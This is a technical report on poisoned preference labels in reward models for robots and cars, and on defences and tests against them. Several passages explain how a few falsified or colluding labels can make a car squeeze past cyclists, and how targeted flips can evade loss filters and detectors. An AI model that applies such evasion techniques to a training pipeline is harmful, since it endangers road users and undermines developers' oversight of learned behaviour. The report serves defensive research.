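| False labels change a reward model | Wu and colleagues' attacks on locomotion tasks | Simulated |
| A wrong reward changes the best policy | The exponential formula; Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Proved for simple cases; simulated |
| A wrong reward produces a physically unsafe movement | The feeding robot, by accident | Simulated |
| False preference data change the trained policy | Nika and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Proved for simple cases; tested on text and in simulated robot control |
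| Corrupted training data change a real robot's movements | Li, Zhao and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | Shown on real arms, through demonstrations |
| False preference labels make a real robot or car act dangerously | No published test apparent | Untested |

The last step is probably possible, since each part of the route has worked in at least one setting. The number of corrupted labels needed is much less certain. The attack rates come from reward models trained on clips of random movement, the formula assumes perfect optimisation, and the real-robot results come from a stronger form of tampering. Multiplying the three wouldn't give a meaningful probability.

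A developer could directly measure whether corrupted preference labels make a robot behave more dangerously. The arm that Guo and colleagues used is cheap and 3D-printable. A team could train two policies for it from the same comparisons, one with a known number of labels flipped, and count how often each policy moves the arm into a marked-off zone. For a car, the equivalent test would have to start in simulation and only then move to a closed track with a foam cyclist.

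## Protecting the labels and training despite bad ones

Developers of preference-trained machines can limit how many false labels any one person can add during collection. They can also use noise-tolerant training, which is designed to learn the right behaviour despite the false labels that get through. Researchers have mostly tested these training methods on random errors, which usually do less damage than the same number of carefully chosen ones. Collection safeguards therefore matter more than noise-tolerant training against a deliberate attacker.

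### Records, caps and signatures

A provenance record stores each label with the rater's identity, the time, the clips and camera views shown, the wording of the question, and the training runs that used the label. If an account later turns out to be compromised, the developer can delete its labels and retrain. Without the record, the developer has to throw away the whole batch or keep the false labels. Raters can work under pseudonyms, but someone must be able to match each pseudonym to a real person, or one attacker could open several accounts.

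Once the developer knows who the raters are, it can cap how much any one of them influences the reward. The cap should apply to each manoeuvre separately, because a rater with 1% of all labels might have supplied most of those about cyclists. In the earlier estimate, five false labels among 44 cyclist comparisons were enough to make the car squeeze through. With a cap of four cyclist labels per rater, one bribed rater could reduce the wide pass's reward advantage only to 0.87. That is still above the 0.8 penalty for waiting, so the car would wait. The drawback is that the developer needs at least 11 raters for those 44 comparisons.

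A digital signature protects labels after collection. The developer runs the finished file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single label. The developer then signs the fingerprint with a private key. The training computer recalculates the fingerprint, and training starts only if it matches the signed one. A signature can't reveal labels that were already false when the developer signed the file. It also wouldn't stop the altered training software that Entezami and Naseh built, which flipped labels after loading them, so the developer should sign the software as well. On a public data set, a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher released.

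All of this is ordinary data-security practice. No published experiment appears to have measured how well it protects a robot's reward.

### Asking more than one person

Several raters can judge the same pair, and the majority decides. Suppose three raters each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

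Five raters would reduce the error to 0.9%. The extra raters cost money, so a developer might reserve them for pairs that involve people or near misses.

The calculation holds only if labelers make errors independently. If a misleading camera angle makes everyone pick the wrong clip in 10% of pairs, the majority is wrong in those pairs no matter how many people vote.

Collusion also means that raters' errors are no longer independent. If a tenth of the raters have taken bribes to favour close passes, and the honest ones still err 10% of the time, a randomly chosen vote on a cyclist pair is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A majority of three is then wrong 9.5% of the time, which is little better than one honest rater. Letting raters choose their own tasks makes this worse, because two colluding raters can join the same panels and decide every pair on them. The developer should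 therefore assign pairs at random and keep raters from seeing who else has the same pair.

Voting also exaggerates agreement. If 80% of people prefer the wide pass, a majority of three voters will choose it 89.6% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority verdicts would learn a reward gap of 2.15 instead of 1.39. Training on all three votes separately avoids this and keeps a record of who disagreed.

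Collecting more than one label for the same pair lets researchers estimate the error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites work on language models in which raters disagreed about 25% of the time. If two raters err independently at a rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. The true error rate could be lower, since some of the disagreement will reflect differences in taste.

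Developers can also add test pairs with known answers, such as a clip with a collision and one without. If each rater must get at least 15 of 20 right, someone who clicks at random passes about 2% of the time, and a rater with a 10% error rate passes about 99% of the time. A bribed rater who answers honestly except when a cyclist appears will also pass. Adding cyclist pairs to the test helps only if raters can't recognise them as test pairs. Only fairly obvious pairs have known answers, so this check can't cover the choice between passing a cyclist at 1.0 metres and at 1.3 metres.

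### Filtering by loss

Some false labels will get past these safeguards, and several training methods are designed to find or outweigh them. RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) looks for labels that contradict what the reward model has learned so far.

RIME first trains the reward model on the labels collected so far, then compares each label with the model's prediction. For a simple choice between two clips, this comparison gives the label's loss in the Bradley–Terry fit. RIME keeps labels with a loss below a threshold. It flips labels that contradict the prediction very strongly and trains on the flipped versions. The threshold changes as training proceeds, and the cycle repeats when new labels arrive.

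Suppose the reward model gives a wide pass a 95% chance of being preferred to a collision. A label that prefers the collision has a loss of 3.0, against 0.05 for the opposite label, so the mistake is easy to find. If the model instead gives one of two similar passes a 55% chance, a label against that pass has a loss of 0.80 and a label for it has a loss of 0.60, so no threshold could reliably separate false labels from true ones.

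According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, RIME's designers reported strong performance with up to 30% of labels wrong at random. The same paper retested it on three simulated walking robots, scored out of 1,000. With 10% of labels wrong at random, a four-legged robot scored 575 with RIME and 268 with PEBBLE, a common method with no noise handling. On the other two robots, the methods scored within 20 points of each other.

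RIME collects new labels during training, so it doesn't transfer easily to a fixed data set. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* tested a simpler filter for that case, which drops up to 30% of the labels in each training step, starting with those with the highest loss. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the filter improved the resulting policy on five of six simulated tasks. With 10% flipped, it helped on only two, perhaps because it was discarding many correct labels. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

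### Keeping policies that break some of the rules

RoDiF, a method by Vatsa and colleagues, trains a policy without trying to identify the false labels. It treats each label as a rule that a good policy should favour the preferred trajectory over the other one. Each rule eliminates the candidate policies that break it. If training enforces every rule, a single false label can eliminate the right policy.

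RoDiF therefore lets a policy break some rules. The developer chooses γ, an upper estimate of the share of false labels, and the method keeps every policy that satisfies at least a fraction 1 − γ of the rules. With 100 labels and γ = 0.3, a policy has to satisfy at least 70 rules. If 20 labels are false, the right policy satisfies the other 80 rules, so the method keeps it.

Neural networks can't learn from a strict count, so each rule instead contributes a score between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly as the policy favours the preferred trajectory more strongly. Training increases the total score until it passes the target set by γ. The loss then flattens, so training does little to satisfy the remaining rules, which are presumably the false ones.

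Vatsa and colleagues tested this on five tasks for simulated robot arms. Each arm could already do its task in several ways, at least some of the time, and the labels favoured one of those ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left. The researchers flipped some labels at random and counted how often the trained arm used the preferred way.

| Task | Before training | Clean labels | 30% of labels flipped |
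|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 41% |

On the obstacle task, RoDiF was also compared with three other ways of training directly on preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, CPO reached 71%, IPO 58% and SimPO 21%. CPO had reached only 69% with clean labels, so the noise didn't hurt it either. RoDiF did better than CPO on this task because it learned the preference better even without noise.

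The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. For the obstacle and pushing tasks, Vatsa and colleagues set γ according to the number of labels they had flipped, which a developer wouldn't know. (For the other three tasks, they used 0.45 throughout.) They also paired every preferred trajectory with every rejected one, so when they flipped 30% of pairs at random, most of each trajectory's labels were still correct. An attacker could instead flip every pair that contained a particular trajectory.

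RoDiF guarantees that the right policy stays in the set, but a wrong one can stay too. Suppose five of 100 labels involve cyclists, and an attacker falsifies all five. The right policy then agrees with 95 labels, while a policy that passes cyclists too closely but drives well otherwise agrees with all 100. Both are well above the threshold of 70, so the threshold gives no reason to prefer the safe policy.

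### Rewarding resemblance to the preferred clips

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, a method that puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, and ignores which clips were paired.

A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers. In every training round, the preferred and rejected piles are each randomly split in half, and a second network combines each half into a single summary. Training pushes the summaries of the two preferred halves towards each other and away from those of the rejected halves. SARA then summarises the whole preferred pile once and freezes the result. A new trajectory earns more reward the more its summary resembles the frozen one.

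A bad clip among the preferred ones does limited harm because it looks unlike most of the others. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a false label that contradicts a large reward gap has an especially large effect on the fit.

The tests used between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs for each of six simulated tasks, four with walking or hopping robots and two with a robot arm in a kitchen. All training used stored recordings. In the clearest case, a hopping robot with 20% of labels flipped at random, SARA scored 83 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The standard reward model, Preference Transformer, scored 50, and the same model with the loss filter scored 63. On another hopping data set, An and colleagues' policy-learning method fell from 108 with the original labels to 29 with 20% flipped, while SARA rose from 80 to 85.

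SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of the 24 combinations of six tasks and four noise levels, by an average of 5.5 points. It was less impressive with unaltered labels, and it came last of the four methods on one kitchen task with 40% of labels flipped.

The dependence on resemblance could be a problem for a car. If nearly all the preferred clips show smooth progress, a correctly preferred clip of the car stopping behind a cyclist would look like an outlier, and stopping might earn little reward. Consistent false labels could also become part of the pattern. The tests covered neither situation.

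### Pooling labels from similar users

Some contradictory labels accurately reflect different tastes, and a noise filter would wrongly discard them. PREC, Kim and colleagues' grouping method, tries to separate users with different tastes before averaging. Users mark single clips as good or bad.

PREC first trains a network, without using the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, so label errors can't distort what the network learns about the robot's movement. It then sorts users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward model to each group's labels. Next, it moves each user to the group whose reward model best explains their answers and retrains the models. Each model also gives a small weight to users from other groups, which keeps a tiny group's model from overfitting to two or three people.

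Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users with different priorities, such as stability or speed, who each rated 50 clips. With five groups, PREC's groups scored 0.54 on a standard measure of separation with a maximum of 1. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the true features behind the users' preferences. They also corrupted the feedback, changing 16% or 28% of the labels. They report that PREC's policies still mostly satisfied users, including the least satisfied 30%, better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

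The PREC experiments didn't include coordinated attackers. A set of malicious accounts with the same false preference would look like a group with a shared taste, and PREC might give it its own reward model. That could protect everyone else, but any honest user placed in that group would get the attackers' policy.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The main objection to these results is that the experimenters mostly chose the false labels at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, made the chance of an error depend on what the clips contained. A program labelled pairs of clips using the true reward, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels according to a rule. One rule concentrated the errors on clips that looked alike. Another flipped the labels on pairs whose clips the current reward model scored almost equally.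 Others combined two criteria of this kind.

These are the average scores over five runs for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot:

| Where the errors fell | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 635 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 435 | 270 | 231 |
| Closest calls | 550 | 673 | 2 | 188 |
| Similar clips and closest calls combined | 562 | 672 | 0 | 280 |

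RIME's filter helped when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. When the same number of errors fell on the closest comparisons, the robot trained with RIME learned almost nothing, while the robot trained with PEBBLE, which has no filter, still learned something. When the reward model predicts close to 50%, correct and incorrect labels both have a loss of about 0.69, so the filter can't distinguish them. The filter's mistakes then affect the next reward model, which is used to filter the next labels.

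According to the paper's abstract, methods without noise handling can beat a noise-robust one in the majority of settings. Leaving out random errors, the paper's results for the three walking and running robots cover 84 combinations of robot, error pattern and error rate. At least one of three methods without noise handling beat RIME, the noise-robust method, in 45 of them. This comparison favours the simpler methods because RIME had to beat the best of three. PEBBLE, one of the three, beat RIME in 30 of the 84, so RIME won most of their direct comparisons. On three robot-arm tasks, at least one of the three methods beat RIME in 15 of 48 combinations.

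Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. In one test, a vision-language model compared images of a cart balancing a pole and got 46% of the pairs wrong. The policy trained on its labels still balanced the pole reasonably well, while a policy trained on labels with 46% random errors failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

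Targeted poisoning resembles the damaging patterns because the attacker chooses which labels to falsify based on what the clips show. Surrounding honest labels help expose a random error, but if an attacker falsifies most of the labels for one manoeuvre, the honest ones become the outliers, as in the earlier loss-filter example.

The January study also tested an attack designed to evade RIME. It flipped labels where the reward model already leaned towards the wrong answer, so that the false labels had a low loss. With 40% of labels flipped, Half-Cheetah scored 26, compared with 309 for random errors. But on a two-legged walking robot, the attack did less damage than random errors at every error rate tested. These experiments flipped far more labels than a bribed rater could, so they show how a filter can fail but not how likely a small attack is to succeed.

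Knowing which kind of labeling error to expect can improve training. When the researchers gave the training software this information and it ignored the pairs most at risk, the walking robot did better than with RIME alone. A developer who suspects an attack on cyclist labels could similarly set those labels aside and collect new ones from different raters.

### What theory can guarantee

A mathematical guarantee can cover every attack up to a given size, including untested ones. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sees the whole data set and can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the recordings.

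The core of their method is a loss filter, which fits a reward function, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that fit best, refits, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. A second algorithm, which also tolerates corrupted data, then finds a policy. They prove an upper limit on how far this policy's reward falls short of the best policy's.

A loss filter can have such a guarantee because of an assumption about *coverage*, which in its strongest version requires the comparisons to provide enough information about every combination of features. The theorem requires a coverage measure ξ to be at least five times ε, the fraction of false labels. Suppose only 2% of comparisons involve different amounts of clearance, with features scaled so that clearance differs by at most 1 and no trajectory's feature vector is longer than 1. Then ξ can't exceed 0.02, and the theorem applies only if less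 than about 0.4% of the labels are false. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, that allows about 40 false labels, while 200 comparisons bear on clearance. The assumption therefore rules out the case in which false labels outnumber honest ones on a rare manoeuvre.

Under this assumption, the limit on lost reward is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker coverage assumptions, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε, so to halve it, a developer would have to cut corruption to a quarter or a sixteenth of its original level, respectively.

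The guarantees also assume that rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear in known features, and that the developer knows ε. For a task with H steps and d features, the √ε limit on the loss is proportional to √ε × H² × d^1.5, while the total reward can't exceed H√d. If the constants are all 1, the limit is below the largest possible reward only when ε is less than 1/(Hd)². With 50 steps and the seven features of an early driving reward, fewer than one label in about 120,000 could be false. The theorem therefore wouldn't rule out a useless policy for a realistic driving data set. The real loss could be much smaller, but Mandal and colleagues' only experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world.

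In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published guarantees for direct preference optimisation against an attacker who flips at most K labels. They use their earlier result that, for policies based on a weighted sum of fixed features, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount. The size of that shift depends on how much the two options differ, not on which one won, so an attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label. Their method, Trim-K, calculates the size of the shift for every pair, removes the K pairs with the largest shifts, and trains on the rest.

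Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and K = 50, the 50 largest shifts are 0.2 each, and the next largest is 0.1. Without the defence, an attacker could change the average push by up to 50 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.010. After trimming, the attacker can change it by at most 50 × 0.1 / 950 = 0.005. But removing 50 pairs also changes the result, even if no label is corrupted, and the formula allows up to 0.015 for that. The guaranteed limit on the total change is therefore 0.020, twice the worst case without the defence.

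This holds in general, not just in the example. The part of the formula that allows for the removed pairs always includes the full effect the attack would have with no defense, so the guarantee a developer can calculate in advance is never better than the one without trimming. Trimming helps if the removed pairs carry much the same information as the rest. For a car that's doubtful, because the pairs that differ most may include the clearest contrasts between safe and dangerous passes. A softer version of the method gives such pairs less weight instead of removing them.

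The theory also requires training to stay within a limited distance of the starting policy. Yang and colleagues tested the methods mainly on three language datasets, with preliminary trials on small neural networks. Hard trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped the pairs with the largest shifts.

RoDiF, Trim-K and Mandal and colleagues' method all need an estimate of how many labels are false, which the labels themselves don't provide. A developer can get one by capping how many labels each rater may supply. If nobody may supply more than 100 of 10,000 labels and the developer wants to withstand three colluding raters, K is 300 and ε is 3%, before adding an allowance for honest mistakes. The developer still has to judge whether three is enough, and the calculation assumes that nobody has taken over the labelling platform.

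## Testing for corruption before and after release

Some false labels can still affect the reward even when developers limit each rater's influence and use noise-tolerant training. Developers can look for signs of these labels in the reward, in the preference data, or in the trained policy's behaviour. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these tests on deliberately poisoned preference labels for a robot or car, so estimates of how well they would expose such an attack are based mostly on other uses.

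| Test | What it needs | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Score known-dangerous trajectories | A library of clips with undisputed answers | Hand-written driving rewards |
| Retrain without one rater or source | The origin of every label, and many training runs | No published trial apparent |
| Trace a bad score to influential labels | A small set of trusted labels | Chatbot labels; demonstrations for real robot arms |
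| Compare the reward with written rules | Accurate positions of roads and road users | Recorded and simulated driving |
| Run the policy in closed-loop simulation | Simulated traffic that reacts to the car | Simulated driving |

### Scoring trajectories with known answers

The easiest test requires no further training. The developer collects pairs of trajectories whose order nobody would dispute, such as a collision and a safe stop, and checks that the reward model ranks them correctly. Knox and colleagues, for example, compared a car that crashes with one that stays parked.

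They also suggest looking for loopholes by taking a trajectory with a fault, changing it as little as possible to remove the fault, and scoring both versions. For the cyclist, a tester could shift one recorded pass sideways in ten-centimetre steps and plot the score against clearance. The size of each score difference matters as well as the order. In the earlier example, two flipped labels left the wide pass ahead on score but still made the car squeeze through.

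Another of their tests measures how much risk a reward accepts. Staying parked is certain, while driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing. The tester finds the probability p of arriving at which the two choices have equal value:

R(parked) = p × R(arrives) + (1 − p) × R(crashes)

Rewards learned from comparisons tend to fail this test even if every label is honest. Suppose 95% of raters prefer staying parked to crashing, and 80% prefer arriving to staying parked. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 2.94 and 1.39, so driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of arriving is p = 2.94 / (2.94 + 1.39) = 0.68. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in three. This happens because the gaps measure how consistently people choose, not how bad a crash is. Failing this test is a reason to add a separate limit on collisions, but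 it isn't evidence of tampering.

A library of test clips covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The reward model for the simulated arm ranked ordinary test clips well, yet the arm learned to spin instead of reaching its target. The library should therefore include clips from the newly trained policy, especially those that the reward model scores highest.

### Retraining without one source

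If a single rater has corrupted the reward, training without that rater's labels should change it noticeably. In the earlier example of 44 cyclist comparisons, one bribed rater flipped five labels, so the wide pass leads 30 to 14 and the gap is 0.76. Without that rater, the count is 30 to 9 and the gap rises to 1.20, enough for the car to wait. Removing an honest rater who chose the wide pass four times out of five changes the count to 26 to 13 and lowers the gap only slightly, to 0.69.

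A large change after leaving out a source shows that the source matters, but not that its labels are false. An honest rater who likes close passes would produce the same numbers as the bribed one. Leaving out one rater at a time can also miss collusion. If 15 raters each falsify one label, the close pass leads 24 to 20, and removing any one of those labels only narrows the lead to 23 to 20. Thirty raters form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the developer would do better to leave out groups that share something, such as a contractor, starting date or payment account.

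Two neural reward models trained on the same labels can differ in scale and still lead to the same policy, which makes them harder to compare. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores such differences. In a simulated maze, learned rewards closer to the true reward by this measure produced better policies, even in a maze not used for training.

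EPIC can fail on learned rewards because it compares them on physically impossible movements, for which the reward model has no training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposed a distance, DARD, that uses an approximate model of the machine's motion to keep the comparison close to the training data. In simulated physical tasks, DARD predicted how well the resulting policies performed much better than earlier measures.

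Either distance could help with leave-one-source-out tests, though neither paper used it that way. The developer would first retrain several times on all the labels to see how much the reward varies by chance. It would also have to calculate the distance for each manoeuvre, because an average over all driving would hide a change that affects only cyclists.

### Tracing a bad score back to its labels

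Once a test has turned up a bad score, the developer can search for the labels that caused it without retraining for each one. An *influence function* estimates how a model's error on trusted examples would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the error on trusted examples) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

A gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a loss fastest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means that the label makes the model fit the trusted examples worse.

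Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in a second experiment 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The method ranked a randomly chosen flipped label as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second. Other statistical detectors scored about 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

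They also ran the method on the original data, without adding any errors. When people reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, the reviewers found 13 wrong. The method is therefore good for choosing which labels to review, but deleting everything it flags would throw away many correct ones.

Fifty trusted examples were enough, provided they matched the problem. With trusted examples from a different data set, the 80% fell to 62%. A developer worried about cyclists would need trusted comparisons about cyclists, from people outside the suspect group of raters. Preparation took about 11 hours for 100,000 labels, but the influence calculation then took 92 seconds, so investigating another incident later would be fairly quick.

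Poisoned preference data is much harder to detect when testers don't know what to look for. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators and reports results for two reward-based detectors. The better one caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs with a 5% false-alarm rate. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 100 poisoned, it would flag about nine poisoned pairs and 495 clean ones. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise found poisoned preferences difficult to detect in language-model data.

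The best evidence from physical robots concerns demonstrations. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 attempts by a robot arm, marked each as a success or a failure, and estimated which demonstrations had made the actions in those attempts more likely. One task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it into position. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the arm failed every time. After they used these estimates to choose the training data, the arm succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

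In a second task, the arm had to pull out a book, and demonstrations with a white background usually showed a horizontal pull. The trained arm often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even with another book stacked on top. Rebalancing the data raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Every demonstration in these experiments completed its task, so searching for bad demonstrations would have missed the problem. A rival method that selects for quality discarded useful lifting demonstrations because they varied more.

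Preference labels are harder to trace because they affect the policy through a reward model. An investigator would have to connect an action to the reward and then the reward to the labels. Agia and colleagues also report that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### Comparing the reward with written rules

Software can check some properties of a path without human judgement, such as whether it hits another vehicle or leaves the road. An auditor can score the same paths with these checks and with the learned reward, then examine the disagreements.

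Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, provide the most detailed comparison for driving. Their reward model takes camera images and a proposed path and predicts several scores. Its training labels came from a simulator, written rules and a larger vision-language model rather than from human raters. They tested it on 5,000 samples:

| Judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the path avoids collisions | 80.6% |
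| Whether it stays on the drivable area | 81.2% |
| Whether it follows the navigation command | 99.9% |
| Whether it obeys red lights and solid lines | 97.6% |

The model did worst on the two judgements that depend most on exact distances. These two matter a great deal, because the overall score is

collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A path that hits a car should get 0 for collision and therefore 0 overall. If the model fails to detect the collision, that path can score close to 1.

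The 97.6% score for legality is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because another model supplied the correct answers. Few paths in the training data broke the law, so if the test set is similar, a model that called every path legal would also score well. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of the benchmark because nearly every path had a perfect comfort score.

They also used the model to choose among four paths from an existing planner. This raised the overall score from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect selector would have reached 93.0. The gain came from the progress score, which rose from 84.4 to 87.1. The collision-avoidance score fell from 98.4 to 98.0, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell slightly. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would have missed both declines.

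Rule-based checks can also be wrong. A collision check, for example, passes a car that misses a cyclist by only 20 centimetres. Xu and colleagues note in their supplement that the standard rule-based score penalises a car for leaving the road to avoid a crash, and that it can't handle a hazard without a clear outline, such as a flock of birds. A person therefore has to decide which side is wrong in each disagreement.

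For robot arms, the automatic check is often a vision-language model that watches the recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touch. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

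### Do human ratings agree with simulation?

The best-rated path in *WOD-E2E* was also the simulator's best 82% of the time. To test this, Xu and colleagues made the simulated car follow each rated path exactly while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road or its route. Choosing the path closest to the one the recorded car took, a common alternative to using ratings, identified the simulator's best path 51% of the time. With three paths per scene, picking at random would succeed about 33% of the time.

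So the ratings contain information about safety and progress that a distance measure lacks. But the experiment tested unaltered ratings, and a similar result wouldn't rule out a few deliberate changes. With 82% agreement across 479 scenes, there are already about 86 disagreements. An attacker who falsified the ratings for five scenes could lower the agreement by only about one percentage point, and by less if some of those ratings already disagreed with the simulator.

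The check also covers only the top-rated path. Raising a dangerous path's rating from 2 to 8 doesn't change the check's result if another path still has a 10, but a policy trained on the ratings would get 8 points for the dangerous path. An auditor could instead compare all three ratings in each scene with the simulator's results and send the disagreements to new raters. That would probably catch an inflated rating for a path that ends in a crash, but it might miss one for a close pass that harms nobody in the simulation.

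### Letting the policy drive

In the rating experiment, the car couldn't leave its path. In *closed-loop simulation*, the policy chooses each action, the traffic responds, and the policy has to deal with the result. Waymo considers it insufficient to test with replayed recordings, in which the traffic can't react.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest how much a replay can miss. When they trained planners with their learned reward and tested them on recordings, comfort stayed at or near 100%. They then trained one in a different simulator, where it drove in a closed loop:

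| Training | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| With the learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| With the rule-based reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| With rules plus learned scores for commands and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Comfort fell sharply with every reward, although every formula included it. The two simulators define comfort differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But if nearly every path gets the maximum comfort score during training, that part of the reward can't train the policy to drive more smoothly.

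Of these tests, only closed-loop simulation shows how a corrupted reward has changed the car's behaviour before the car is on the road. Its results still depend on what the simulator contains and measures. If simulated cyclists never wobble, a car that habitually passes too closely may cause no collisions, so the test should record clearance as well. The driving should also be scored independently of the reward under test.

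### How many tests are enough

A car that fails in a fraction p of scenes has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of completing 3,000 randomly chosen test scenes without a failure. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about one scene in 1,000.

A perfect result on 3,000 random test scenes is weak evidence about how a car handles rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 scenes, the chance that the sample includes it at least once is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. The car could fail every time it meets that situation and still have a 74% chance of a perfect result. A 95% chance of including the situation at least once would require about 30,000 random tests. A fleet that drives through a million scenes a day would meet it about 100 times a day.

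Imperfect judges weaken the result further. If an automatic judge catches only 60% of failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failure put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 0.17% instead of 0.1%. The tests must also be independent, so 60 small variations on each of 50 scenes don't count as 3,000 independent tests.

Targeted selection greatly reduces the number of tests needed for rare situations. If a developer runs 300 examples of a situation that occurs once in 10,000 scenes and sees no failures, the failure rate within that situation is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The situation therefore adds less than about one failure per million scenes overall. Random testing would need about three million scenes without a failure to establish a limit that low.

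The software and human filters that Xu and colleagues applied to real driving logs, described earlier, kept about 0.03% of the miles, so any event that passes both is roughly 3,000 times as common in the selection as in the full logs. But the tests cover only events that fit the selection rules. The published rules for the cyclist category cover cyclists who lose control and groups of cyclists. An ordinary close pass of one cyclist fits neither, though a separate rule for overtaking on narrow roads might catch it.

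The 1% limit also holds only if the 300 examples resemble what the car will meet on the road. If they all take place in daylight, they will miss corruption that affects the reward only for cyclists at dusk. A sensible test programme would combine random scenes with targeted ones, including some of the manoeuvres with the fewest labels or raters.

### Faults that appear on the road

After release, robots and vehicles encounter situations that testers didn't choose. Crashes, hard braking, takeovers and complaints can reveal faults, and companies must report some of these events to regulators. Waymo's retraining cycle, described earlier, uses the Critic and feedback from riders and communities.

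To notice a corrupted reward, a developer has to count events by manoeuvre and software version. Suppose drivers took over in 20 of 10,000 cyclist passes before an update and in 40 of 10,000 afterwards. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. If the developer counted only total takeovers, which were normally 2,000, the extra 20 would fall within the usual variation.

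Each source of reports misses some problems. A driver who gets used to close passes may stop intervening, and a robotaxi has no driver to take over. A passenger stuck behind a cyclist can complain in an app, while the cyclist may not know whom to contact. Complaints about slow driving could therefore outnumber complaints about close passes even if close passes are the bigger problem.

The same reports can corrupt the next version if they become training labels. Impatient drivers who accelerate past cyclists would teach the car to do the same, and sincere complaints about delays would have a similar effect. Someone could also corrupt the labels deliberately by staging takeovers or sending complaints from many accounts. It is safer to use field reports only to find scenes, and have randomly assigned raters judge them without seeing who complained or what the driver did. The developer should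 also reserve some reported events solely for testing later versions.

### Rollback and relabelling

Returning the fleet to an earlier software version is the quickest response to a serious fault. To choose the right version, the developer needs the provenance record described earlier, extended to show which reward model, training software and starting policy went into each release. The older version may lack fixes for other hazards, so the developer also needs its test results on file.

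A policy trained from a corrupted one can keep the corrupted behavior even after the false labels are deleted. In the earlier example, a false advantage raised the rate of close passes from 5% to 89%. If the developer corrects the reward to favor neither pass and continues training from that policy, the formula still gives a rate of 89%. Training has to restart from a version that predates the false labels, or the new labels have to favor the opposite behavior. The same applies to any reward model that helped filter or generate later labels.

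Retraining from scratch fails if the developer has identified only part of the poisoned data, because the rest puts the hidden trigger back into the new model. The method in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) instead removes the trigger from the trained model. It lowers accuracy by an average of 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for the method it builds on.

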